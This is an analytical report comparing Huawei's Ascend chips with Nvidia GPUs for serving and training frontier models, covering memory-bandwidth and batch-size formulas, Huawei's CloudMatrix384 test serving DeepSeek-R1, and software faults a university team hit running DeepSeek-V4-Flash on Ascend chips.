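# Chinese AI chips for running and for training frontier models

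## What training and inference each ask of a chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, calls its accelerators GPUs. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, calls its Ascend accelerators NPUs. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia does. This is a serious handicap for anyone in China who wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world.

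Relying on Chinese chips may be a smaller handicap for someone who already has a frontier model. Suppose a Chinese company or state agency obtained the weights of an American frontier model, the file of numbers that holds what the model learned in training. Whether it could run the model on Chinese chips would depend on how good the chips are and how many there are. The qualities that make a chip good for running a finished model differ from those that make it good for training a new one.

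Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain foreign buyers or require a licence for it. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes how US controls keep China from getting Nvidia's best GPUs and the machines, made by the Dutch firm ASML, that print the finest circuits.

### From weights to a working model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with the weights and code that does the multiplications in the right order can run the model. The weights aren't tied to the brand of chip that produced them, although some chips lack the number formats developers use to store them.

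Fitting a model's weights in memory is the easy part of running it. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. Five of Huawei's newest chips, with 144 GB each, can hold them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) puts Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion weights, which would need twenty chips. The leading American labs do not publish the sizes of their models, so any estimate of how many chips their stolen weights would need depends on a guess. But even a model several times larger than K3 would fit in a few racks. It is harder to produce text quickly and for many users at once.

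Training produces a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model starts with random weights and predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, while the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then makes the model useful through worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to good attempts. After that, the weights stay fixed, and running the model to answer requests is called inference, or serving.

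Post-training involves both training and inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that most of the time in modern reinforcement learning goes to generating candidate answers, which is inference, and comparatively little to updating weights. A chip that handles inference well can therefore do a good part of post-training too.

### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user pastes in a 4,000-token contract and asks for a summary, the chips first process the contract in a stage called prefill. Because all 4,000 tokens are available from the start, the chips can process them in parallel. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all 4,000 tokens, so arithmetic speed, rather than memory, usually limits prefill. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) likens prefill to training for this reason.

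During prefill the model also computes numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer, which it will use when processing later tokens. The serving software stores them in memory as the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole contract again for each word of the summary.

The next stage is decode, in which the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each new token, the chip must reread the weights from memory, along with the KV cache, but it performs only one multiplication and one addition per weight. An Nvidia H100, the chip that set the standard from 2022, can do about 590 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Decoding for a single user requires only two, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

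Prefill and decode also interfere with each other on shared chips, because a long prompt can delay answers already in progress. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives this as a reason to run them on separate hardware. Huawei has designed its current generation around that split. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei executive Eric Xu announced two chips with the same processor but different memory. The Ascend 950PR has cheaper, slower memory for prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks the design also reflects a shortage, because fast memory is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

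### Two formulas

If reading memory sets the pace of decode, a simple ceiling follows. For a single stream of output:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a chip running one with 70 billion one-byte weights must read at least 70 GB per token. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user. The limit is 48 for the H100 (3.35 TB/s), 23 for the 950PR (1.6 TB/s), and 114 for Nvidia's much newer B300. This limit doesn't depend on arithmetic speed, so a chip with half the H100's arithmetic speed can have a higher limit than the H100.

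Nobody serves one user at a time if they can help it. Operators group requests into batches, so that a chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. The reading takes the same time as before and the arithmetic grows with each request added. At some batch size the two take equally long, and beyond it arithmetic is the limit. Call the number of weights *P*, the bandwidth *B*, the peak operations per second *C* and the batch size *b*. With one-byte weights, reading takes *P/B* seconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight per request, takes *2Pb/C*. Setting them equal, the size of the model drops out:

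*b = C ÷ 2B*

The H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. Dividing the first figure by twice the second, with both in trillions, gives about 295. The 950DT does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 4 TB/s, which gives 125. The H20, a chip from the H100 generation that Nvidia cut down to comply with export controls, is widely reported to do 296 trillion operations per second at 4 TB/s, which gives 37.

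A low number here means that a chip has plenty of bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. Below a batch of 125, the 950DT's weak arithmetic doesn't slow decode, and on paper it produces about a fifth more text than an H100. The H100 matches it at about 150 requests and is twice as fast from 295 upward. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic but is still faster than the H100 up to a batch of about 44. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, reports a similar result from a simulation, in which halving the cores in a modelled H100 made decode only 22% slower.

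Both formulas are cases of the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference. In this model, a chip's attainable speed is either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte, whichever is lower. The same survey notes that requests in a batch share the weights but each has its own KV cache. The part of the model that reads the cache therefore stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch, which the batch formula does not account for.

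Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, stores about 0.33 MB of keys and values per token at two bytes per number, or 1.3 GB for the 4,000-token contract. A 950DT that holds the 70 GB of weights has 74 GB left, enough for about 56 such requests, well short of 125. Spreading the model over eight chips makes room for roughly 800 requests, but each decode step then has to read more than a terabyte of cache. That takes the eight chips around 34 milliseconds, against about 14 for the arithmetic at rated speed. With long contexts, memory bandwidth can therefore limit decode even when the batch is large. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms, with the cache growing in proportion to both batch size and context length. Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. The design of DeepSeek's models cuts it by up to 93.3%,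 according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

### Why experts raise the figure

Most large models are now mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. In each layer, the biggest block is replaced with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token.

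For a single stream, this means the chips read about 37 GB per token instead of 671 GB, so every 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth allows at most 108 tokens per second, compared with 6 for a dense model of the same size.

Batching works less well when different tokens go to different experts, because a chip that has fetched one expert's weights can use them only for the tokens sent to that expert. If the model uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives on average one token in 32. To give each expert 125 tokens, the 950DT therefore needs a batch 32 times larger, about 4,000 tokens. The H100 needs about 9,400 and the H20 about 1,200. For Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts, the 950DT's figure rises to 7,000. These numbers assume that the router spreads tokens evenly, and they apply only to the expert blocks, since every token passes through the rest of the model. At smaller batch sizes, the arithmetic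 units sit idle while the chip fetches scattered expert weights. *ThAME* (2026), another chip proposal, calls this the main bottleneck of inference on conventional designs.

For the models that a Chinese operator would most want to run, decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. But running them efficiently takes thousands of simultaneous requests and many chips joined by a fast network, because one chip cannot hold all the experts or all the caches.

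### What training adds

The training text already exists, so training has no decode stage, and the chips can process millions of tokens in parallel, using each weight they read many times. Training is therefore limited mainly by arithmetic. The usual estimate is six operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction, as in inference, and four to work out how each weight should change. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for K3, assuming 35 trillion tokens of training text because Moonshot has not disclosed the amount. One 950DT running at its full rated eight-bit speed would need about 760 years to perform them.

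The work therefore has to be split across thousands of chips. In each step, every chip computes changes to the weights from its own share of the text. The cluster has to combine all those changes before the next step can begin, so one slow machine can hold up all the others. Epoch AI notes that as clusters grow to tens of thousands of chips, communication takes up more of the time and the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. This lowers utilization, the share of the chips' rated speed that goes to useful work.

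Hardware faults also disrupt training more than inference. If each chip ran for five years between faults, a training cluster of 50,000 would still have a fault about every 53 minutes. Operators save the state of the run at intervals, and after a bad failure they restart from the last save and lose the work done since. Subtler faults, such as errors that build up in low-precision arithmetic, can spoil a run without stopping it. Faults disrupt inference much less because a serving fleet runs many separate copies of the model. When one copy goes down, the operator sends its users to another.

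The cluster has to keep working for many months. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs would take roughly 49 days to complete a K3-sized run, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and downtime. They estimate that the same number of Nvidia GB300s (the B300 paired with Nvidia's own processor) would take about five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model, with the rest used for experiments, smaller trial versions and post-training.

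A comparison of one GB300 with one 950DT shows a much larger Nvidia lead in training than in inference. The Nvidia chip leads by about two to one in memory capacity and bandwidth, about three to one in delivered inference, and eight or ten to one in delivered training. The last two ratios are rough because they come from an engineering model rather than side-by-side runs, and the training ratio also depends on an assumed utilization of about 30%. The ratios fall in the order one would expect from the formulas.

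Training needs fast arithmetic as well as high bandwidth, both to memory and between chips. Huawei assigns training to the 950DT rather than the 950PR because of the bandwidth requirement.

### The chips side by side

The table gives rated speeds in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second). These speeds exclude the doubling that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. The last column applies the batch formula to each chip.

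| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Batch where arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s (inferred) | about 0.75, integer only (inferred) | not supported | about 235 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 1.5, integer only | not supported | about 235 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 or 112 GB (disputed) | 1.6 TB/s as announced | 1.0 as announced | 2 or 1.56 (disputed) | about 310 |
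| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB, also a 96 GB version | 4.0 TB/s | 1.0 | 2 | 125 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.296 | not supported | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.98 | not supported | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.98 | not supported | 206 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 4.5 | 13.5 | 281 |

Some of the Huawei entries are uncertain. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Its 8-bit speed is calculated from test results by Zuo and colleagues, who report both tokens per second and tokens per second per unit of rated speed. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.5 petaflops. The 910B row is even less certain because the table simply halves the 910C's bandwidth and speed. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes the 910C as two 910Bs in one package.

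The main dispute is over the specifications of the 950PR. Huawei announced the chip with 128 GB of memory and 2 petaflops at 4 bits. In March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350, a card built on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gave the card's specifications as 1.56 petaflops and up to 112 GB, while TrendForce, relaying a Chinese trade report, put it at 2 petaflops. The card may run the chip below its full speed, but Huawei has not reconciled the numbers. Its claim that the card delivers 2.87 times the performance of an H20 is also hard to interpret, because the H20's generation lacks native 4-bit arithmetic, as Tech Edition's *Huawei unveils Atlas 350 accelerator with high-performance AI compute capabilities* (2026) notes.

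The first cluster built on the 950DT, the chip that matters most for decode, began work only in November 2026 and serves customers outside China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei has already moved up the chip's successor. Xu said in the keynote that the Ascend 960 would arrive at the end of 2027, but ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that a 960DT with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth is due in the first quarter of that year. That would exceed the B300's bandwidth, though Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches 22 TB/s.

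Comparing the chips by price gives a similar result to the formulas. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

Analysts who total the computing power of many chips usually convert each chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. For the 910C, which lacks the 8-bit floating-point format, it divides the 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion. A 950DT counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents, while the older 910C, at roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counts as 0.79, even though Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. The unit is a reasonable measure for training, at least before accounting for utilization,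 but it can be badly misleading for serving. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, yet it generates text faster than an H100 when the batch is small.

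## Serving DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's 384-chip system

Huawei's 910C has about 5% less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H100, so in theory it should generate text almost as fast. In June 2025 Zuo and colleagues, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, published a test that supports this fairly well. They served DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384, a Huawei machine that joins 384 of the chips. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips and released the weights publicly. The test therefore resembles the situation of an operator who has a strong model's weights but only Chinese chips to run it on, except that Huawei's own engineers took part.

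### The machine

CloudMatrix384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the 384 accelerators and the 192 general-purpose processors (CPUs) that manage them, and the other four hold network switches. Each accelerator, a 910C, consists of two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. The serving software treats each die as its own processor.

CloudMatrix384's network is unusual because it moves data between servers almost as fast as within them. In an ordinary cluster, data moves about ten times faster inside a server than between servers, so developers try to keep chips that exchange data constantly within one server. In CloudMatrix384, each AI chip can send data to any other at about 400 GB/s, and all of them can send at once without slowing each other down. Crossing from one server to another reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Engineers call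 a group of chips connected this tightly a supernode. The CPUs are on the same network, so any AI chip can also read the ordinary memory attached to any CPU.

### How the software divides the work

Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 384 chips. They assigned 96 to prefill, in six groups of 16, and 160 to decode, in one group. They also pooled the CPU memory in the same servers to store KV caches from earlier requests.

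When a prompt arrives, a prefill group checks whether the shared memory already holds keys and values for the start of the prompt, for example because it begins with standard instructions or an earlier turn of the same conversation. The group loads what it finds, computes the rest and produces the first token. It then sends the finished cache to the decode group over a separate network, so the transfer doesn't interfere with traffic between the decode chips. Since every chip can reach the shared memory at about the same speed, the scheduler can send a request to whichever chips are free. When the shared memory already held keys and values for 90% of a prompt's tokens, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without the shared memory, and users waited 59% less time for the first token.

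In the decode group, the software places one expert on each of the 320 dies, an arrangement called expert parallelism. The dies hold R1's 256 experts, 32 copies of a shared expert that processes every token, and 32 spare copies that take some load off busy experts. DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia chips used 144 GPUs for decode, with three experts on each. A die with one expert reads fewer weights at each step, so it finishes sooner.

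Spreading the experts across dies adds communication. In each of R1's 58 layers with experts, every token's data has to travel to the eight dies holding its chosen experts, and the results have to come back. Zuo and colleagues wrote software that shrinks the outgoing data to eight bits per number and writes it directly into the receiving die's memory. With 256 dies, sending took 152 microseconds and returning took 149. DeepSeek's software took 194 and 360 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Over all 58 layers, the exchanges on Huawei's system would add about 17 milliseconds to every step if the chips did nothing else in the meantime.

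To avoid that delay, the software splits each batch in two. While one half goes through attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache, the other half goes through the experts and the exchanges around them. Each die uses 16 of its 24 matrix cores for attention and 8 for the experts, so both take about 600 microseconds per layer. The overlap raised decode throughput by 6% to 9% and prefill throughput by 23% to 31%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, reported a 35% gain from overlapping on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute their smaller gain in decode to the faster network, which leaves less waiting time to fill.

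The last technique produces more than one token per decode step. The model predicts one extra token, and the next step checks that prediction alongside its normal work. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of predictions would be right, so a step yields 1.7 tokens on average. At the main test's batch size, checking makes each step about 44% longer, so the system generates roughly 18% more tokens per second overall. If fewer than 44% of the predictions were right, the technique would slow the system down.

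### What the tests measured

In its default configuration, the system processed 5,655 input tokens per second per chip during prefill. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes the router spreads tokens perfectly evenly over the experts.

In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while handling 96 requests at once, with 49.4 milliseconds between tokens, so each user would see about 20 tokens per second. The whole decode group had 15,360 requests in progress, about twice what the batch formula requires to keep a 910C's arithmetic units busy in R1's expert layers. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds, each chip could handle only eight requests at once, and its throughput fell to 538 tokens per second. Generating text three times as fast therefore takes between three and four times as much chip time per token.

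Throughput also depends on the length of prompts and answers. When each was 1,024 tokens long, the caches were smaller, so the batch could grow to 128, and each chip generated 2,733 tokens per second.

The prefill and decode figures come from separate measurements, and a real service would reach both only with the right ratio of prompt tokens to output tokens. At the default prefill rate, the 96 prefill chips can take in about 133 prompts of 4,096 tokens per second. To keep the 160 decode chips fully busy, each prompt would have to produce about 2,300 tokens of output. That is plausible for R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, but not for a model that gives short replies. The operator can move chips between the two pools as the ratio changes.

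### The comparison with Nvidia

The table gives the paper's results per chip beside the Nvidia results it cites.

| Stage and system | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per rated teraflop | Decode batch | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, Huawei 910C, default | 5,655 | 3.76 | | |
| Prefill, SGLang on H100, default | 6,288 | 3.18 | | |
| Prefill, Huawei 910C, perfect balance | 6,688 | 4.45 | | |
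| Prefill, SGLang on H100, perfect balance | 7,417 | 3.75 | | |
| Prefill, DeepSeek on H800, test run | 7,839 | 3.96 | | |
| Prefill, DeepSeek on H800, live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | | |
| Decode, Huawei 910C | 1,943 | 1.29 | 96 | 49.4 ms |
| Decode, SGLang on H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 128 | about 55.6 ms |
| Decode, DeepSeek on H800, test run | 2,325 | 1.17 | 128 | about 50.2 ms |
| Decode, DeepSeek on H800, live service | 1,850 | 0.93 | not given | about 50 ms |

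Huawei and SiliconFlow ran the Ascend tests themselves, on Huawei's cloud. They took the Nvidia figures from material that DeepSeek and the SGLang developers had published, so nobody ran both kinds of chip under the same conditions.

Test conditions match most closely in the comparisons with SGLang. Both sides used prompts of about 4,000 tokens and prefill batches of the same size, and both decode results assume that 70% of guesses are right. The 910C's throughput is about 10% lower than the H100's in default prefill, in perfectly balanced prefill and in decode. In decode, though, SGLang handled a third more requests at once per chip, which raises throughput, and took about 12% longer per token. DeepSeek's test run had 20% higher decode throughput than Huawei's, at nearly the same time per token. The 910C does beat DeepSeek's live service, but that is weak evidence about the chips, because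 a live service has to handle uneven traffic and prompts of every length.

Zuo and colleagues also divide each result by the chip's rated arithmetic speed, which puts Huawei ahead of Nvidia. The 910C's 8-bit rating is about a quarter below the H100's, so the division raises every Huawei result by 32% relative to Nvidia's and turns a 10% deficit in decode into a 17% lead.

The measure has some meaning for prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit and a high score shows that the software uses the chip well. For decode, a high score mostly reflects a chip having less arithmetic capacity. *SPAD* simulates an H100 with half its cores, which would score over 50% higher than a full H100 despite being slower. Dividing by memory bandwidth is fairer for decode, and it puts the 910C about 6% behind the H100.

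Performance per chip matters when planning a fleet because Huawei can make only a limited number of chips. The 910C counts as 0.79 H100-equivalents but did about 0.9 of an H100's work in these tests. Two measurements of individual operations make this plausible. Huawei's attention software reached 84% of the 910C's rated memory bandwidth and about 65% of its rated arithmetic speed, compared with 90% and 67% for DeepSeek's software on the H800. The team had to write much of Huawei's software by hand for R1's design. It also converted the model to 8-bit integers, which had little effect on benchmark scores.

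### Power

By 2025 Nvidia's best system was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares it with CloudMatrix384, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. CloudMatrix384 draws 559 kilowatts, 3.9 times the Nvidia rack's 145, and has 1.7 times the 16-bit arithmetic throughput, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. It therefore uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of arithmetic throughput and 1.8 times as much per unit of bandwidth. The bandwidth ratio is more relevant to decode. These ratios come from specifications rather than from measurements of the systems serving a model.

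In China the extra power is cheap. The system draws 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, so a chip generating 1,943 tokens per second uses about 0.75 joules per token. At the $56 per megawatt-hour that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, the electricity to decode a million output tokens costs about one cent. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, SemiAnalysis's original study, that China is short of chips rather than power, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. For an operator there, needing more than five times as many chips per system is a bigger problem than the electricity bill.

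### Whether larger groups help

Patel and colleagues recount that Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, linking 256 H100s, then dropped it because the optical parts made it expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix384 needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack uses copper, which is cheaper but only works over short distances. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) puts the practical limit for Nvidia's links at about a metre.

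Every GPU in the Nvidia rack can send 900 GB/s to the others at the same time, more than twice the rate in CloudMatrix384. The rate drops to 100 GB/s for traffic leaving the rack. This drop hardly matters for R1, because the rack's 72 GPUs have ample memory for the model and each can run three or four experts quickly. Huawei needs a larger group because its chips are weaker.

Larger groups lose some efficiency. When Zuo and colleagues went from 8 dies to 256, the rate at which each die sent tokens to experts fell from 71 to 54 GB/s, which they describe as a bottleneck still to be fixed. The links can carry about 196 GB/s per die, so their bandwidth wasn't the limit. Epoch AI makes a similar point about larger systems, noting that traffic between experts consists of many small messages and that speed depends more on how fast a chip can send and receive them than on the link's bandwidth.

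In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips of the 950 generation. At this size Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. According to Epoch AI, 64 chips share a cabinet, 16 cabinets form a block of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight blocks. Each chip can send about 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how severe the congestion would be.

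Slow long-distance links may not matter much for serving, because the number of experts limits how large a group of chips is useful. R1 filled 320 dies, and even Kimi K3, with 896 experts per layer, would fit in one block of 1,024 chips with one expert per chip. An operator would run separate copies of the model in separate blocks, with little traffic between them. The operator could also put about 14 experts on each chip and keep a whole copy inside one 64-chip cabinet, giving up some speed per user for shorter connections. Slow long-distance links should matter more in training, where all the chips have to combine their results at every step.

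The SuperPoDs Huawei has shown are smaller than the one it announced. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reports that the first, shown at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, had 1,024 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives the same number for a machine due at a conference in October. It also repeats Huawei's claim that each hop across the network now takes 200 nanoseconds instead of two microseconds, which would help with small messages. Epoch AI considers the results from production workloads too limited to assume that larger systems make up for the weaker chips.

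### What has replaced the 910C

The R1 results are out of date. DeepSeek has replaced the model and serves its successors partly on Ascend chips, and Nvidia now has much faster hardware. Serving software has also changed. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of a GB300 rack in which each GPU produced 1,920 tokens per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed per user. The 384-chip machine is still widely used. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes. If all of them have 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 accelerators in total.

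For new serving systems, Huawei has replaced the 910C with the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. The 950DT has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C but only about two-thirds of its rated 8-bit speed. It should therefore do best at fast replies to small batches, where CloudMatrix384 was weakest. In large batches like the one behind the 1,943 figure, arithmetic speed matters more, so the 950DT may need models in 4-bit form to outperform the 910C.

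## Software faults met by a small team on 16 Ascend chips

Huawei engineers helped to get R1 running well on CloudMatrix384, but most operators would have only the software Huawei gives to everyone. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how a small team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used that software to run two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer DeepSeek model, on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both versions worked only after twelve changes to the source code of the serving software, and the service still crashed from time to time under heavy use.

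### CANN and the serving plugin

AI developers mostly write models in PyTorch as a series of steps called operators, such as multiplying two matrices or picking the eight highest scores from a list. Each operator needs at least one small program, called a kernel, to run on the chip, and a chip gets near its rated speed only with kernels that suit it. Nvidia's software for writing and running kernels is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. CANN includes a library of ready-made kernels, a compiler and a library for passing data between chips. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it still years behind CUDA.

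Ascend kernels are hard to write. Each core has one unit for matrix arithmetic and another for most other calculations. The programmer has to split the data into pieces that fit the core's small memories, schedule the transfers and keep both units busy. Each new model family also has its own variants of attention and expert routing, which need new kernels, often in several number formats. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *CANN Bench*, a Huawei test of AI-written kernels, that people writing kernels by hand can't keep up.

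Nvidia also has to keep up with new models, but it gets more help from frontier AI companies, which push its chips to their limits and find weak spots for it to fix. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way as more Chinese developers move to Ascend. These developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train its R2 model on Ascend.

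*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a report on a model that reads and generates images, shows some of what carries over from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. One added line of code redirected all the calls to Nvidia's software, so the developers didn't have to rewrite them. But the GPU version ran the model's experts with a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, and the developers had to rebuild that part from Huawei's own kernels.

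Yu's team used vLLM, a popular open-source program, for serving models. It runs on Huawei's chips through a plugin called vLLM-Ascend, which replaces large parts of vLLM with Ascend versions. The plugin has a separate codebase that changes quickly. It supports only some of vLLM's features on Nvidia chips, and the supported features vary from version to version.

### Two models on one machine

The first model was a judge. It used a rubric to score the answers that twenty other language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had given to questions about values and safety. Each of the twenty had tens of thousands of prompts, so steady throughput mattered more than quick replies. The judge took up about 300 GB with its numbers stored in 8 bits.

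The second model could also read images. The team used a small trained connector to join the image-reading part of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to V4-Flash. They kept the combined model in 16-bit form, which took up about 540 GB.

Each chip had 64 GB of memory, the same as a 910B or one half of a 910C. To spread a model over several chips, operators usually start with tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices in every layer so that all the chips work on the same token. The way V4-Flash groups its attention heads limits this to eight chips. Eight chips hold 512 GB, which is too little for the image model, so the team also had to use pipeline parallelism, putting the earlier layers on eight chips and the later layers on the other eight. Each chip then held about 36 GB of weights, leaving about 23 GB for the KV cache and working data.

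### What went wrong

The twelve patches fixed separate defects in the plugin. One was in its support for V4-Flash's sparse attention, which reads only part of the KV cache for each token. The plugin set aside memory for sparse attention only if the model was labelled as text-only, so the image model started up normally and then crashed on the first real prompt. Another buffer was the right size for decode but too small for prefill.

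Yu lists five of the defects, and at least four of them arise only with images or a pipeline. Huawei's reference setup for the text model has neither, so nobody had tested those parts of the code. Someone serving a text model that fits on eight chips would avoid these four defects. Newer chips make it easier to fit a model on eight, because eight 950DTs with 144 GB each have 1,152 GB of memory, about twice what the image model needs.

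The most dangerous fault made the output wrong without causing a crash or an error message. V4-Flash carries several parallel versions of each token's data from layer to layer. At the boundary between the two groups of chips, the plugin merged these versions into one, then made copies of the result on the other side, so all the versions were identical from the middle of the network onwards. The team fixed this by passing every version across the boundary. To catch such faults, Yu recommends comparing results layer by layer with an implementation known to be correct, which someone with stolen weights might not have.

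Under sustained load, the serving process also crashed when a core tried to move data to or from an address outside the memory's range. Because these errors came and went with load and the shape of the data, Yu suspects rare cases that Huawei's kernels handle badly, rather than broken hardware. The error messages consisted of code numbers and raw dumps of the chip's state, and the team couldn't trace them to a cause. It instead ran a watchdog program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. A cold start took several minutes, partly because the software had to compile kernels first. Yu doesn't say how often the service crashed, so the share of time lost is unknown.

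Several features that speed up serving on Nvidia chips were also unreliable.

| Feature | How it saves time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence parallelism | Divides the tokens' data among the chips between some steps | Off for the image model, because the image data arrived undivided |
| Fused expert routing | Combines communication and expert arithmetic in one kernel | Off for the image model, because it needs token numbers that are missing during a start-up memory test |
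| Graph capture | Records the sequence of kernels once and replays it | Off for the image model; on for the judge, in an experimental mode that can hang |
| Speculative decoding | Yields more than one token per step, as in the R1 test | Set up for the judge, but safest switched off |

Yu doesn't measure how much speed is lost without speculative decoding. In Huawei's test of R1, it added roughly 18% to throughput, so the loss is noticeable but not severe.

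The judge's throughput peaked at about four streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, each stream ran roughly five times slower, and total throughput fell. These stream counts can't be compared directly with the 96 requests per chip in Huawei's R1 test, because each stream must have contained several requests for dozens to be waiting, and Yu doesn't say how many. The fall in throughput under extra load still suggests a problem in the software or its settings, since Huawei's engineers ran large batches on the same generation of chips.

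### How much the study shows

The image model eventually ran correctly. It scored 57.8% on MMMU, a set of questions about images, and 48.0% on the harder MMMU-Pro, answering directly without reasoning first. These scores matched or beat the same model's results in the framework its developers normally use. Yu treats them as confirmation that both models ran correctly, but neither test was run on the judge. The evidence for the judge is weaker. The team used it for scoring and reports that it served correctly.

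These results cover one machine, one line of plugin versions and an older generation of chips. Nobody ran the same models on Nvidia hardware for comparison, and a new model with an unusual attention mechanism and an added image reader might well need some patches there too. Yu says the two models are meant to stress the hardest parts of the software and expects later versions to fix several of the defects.

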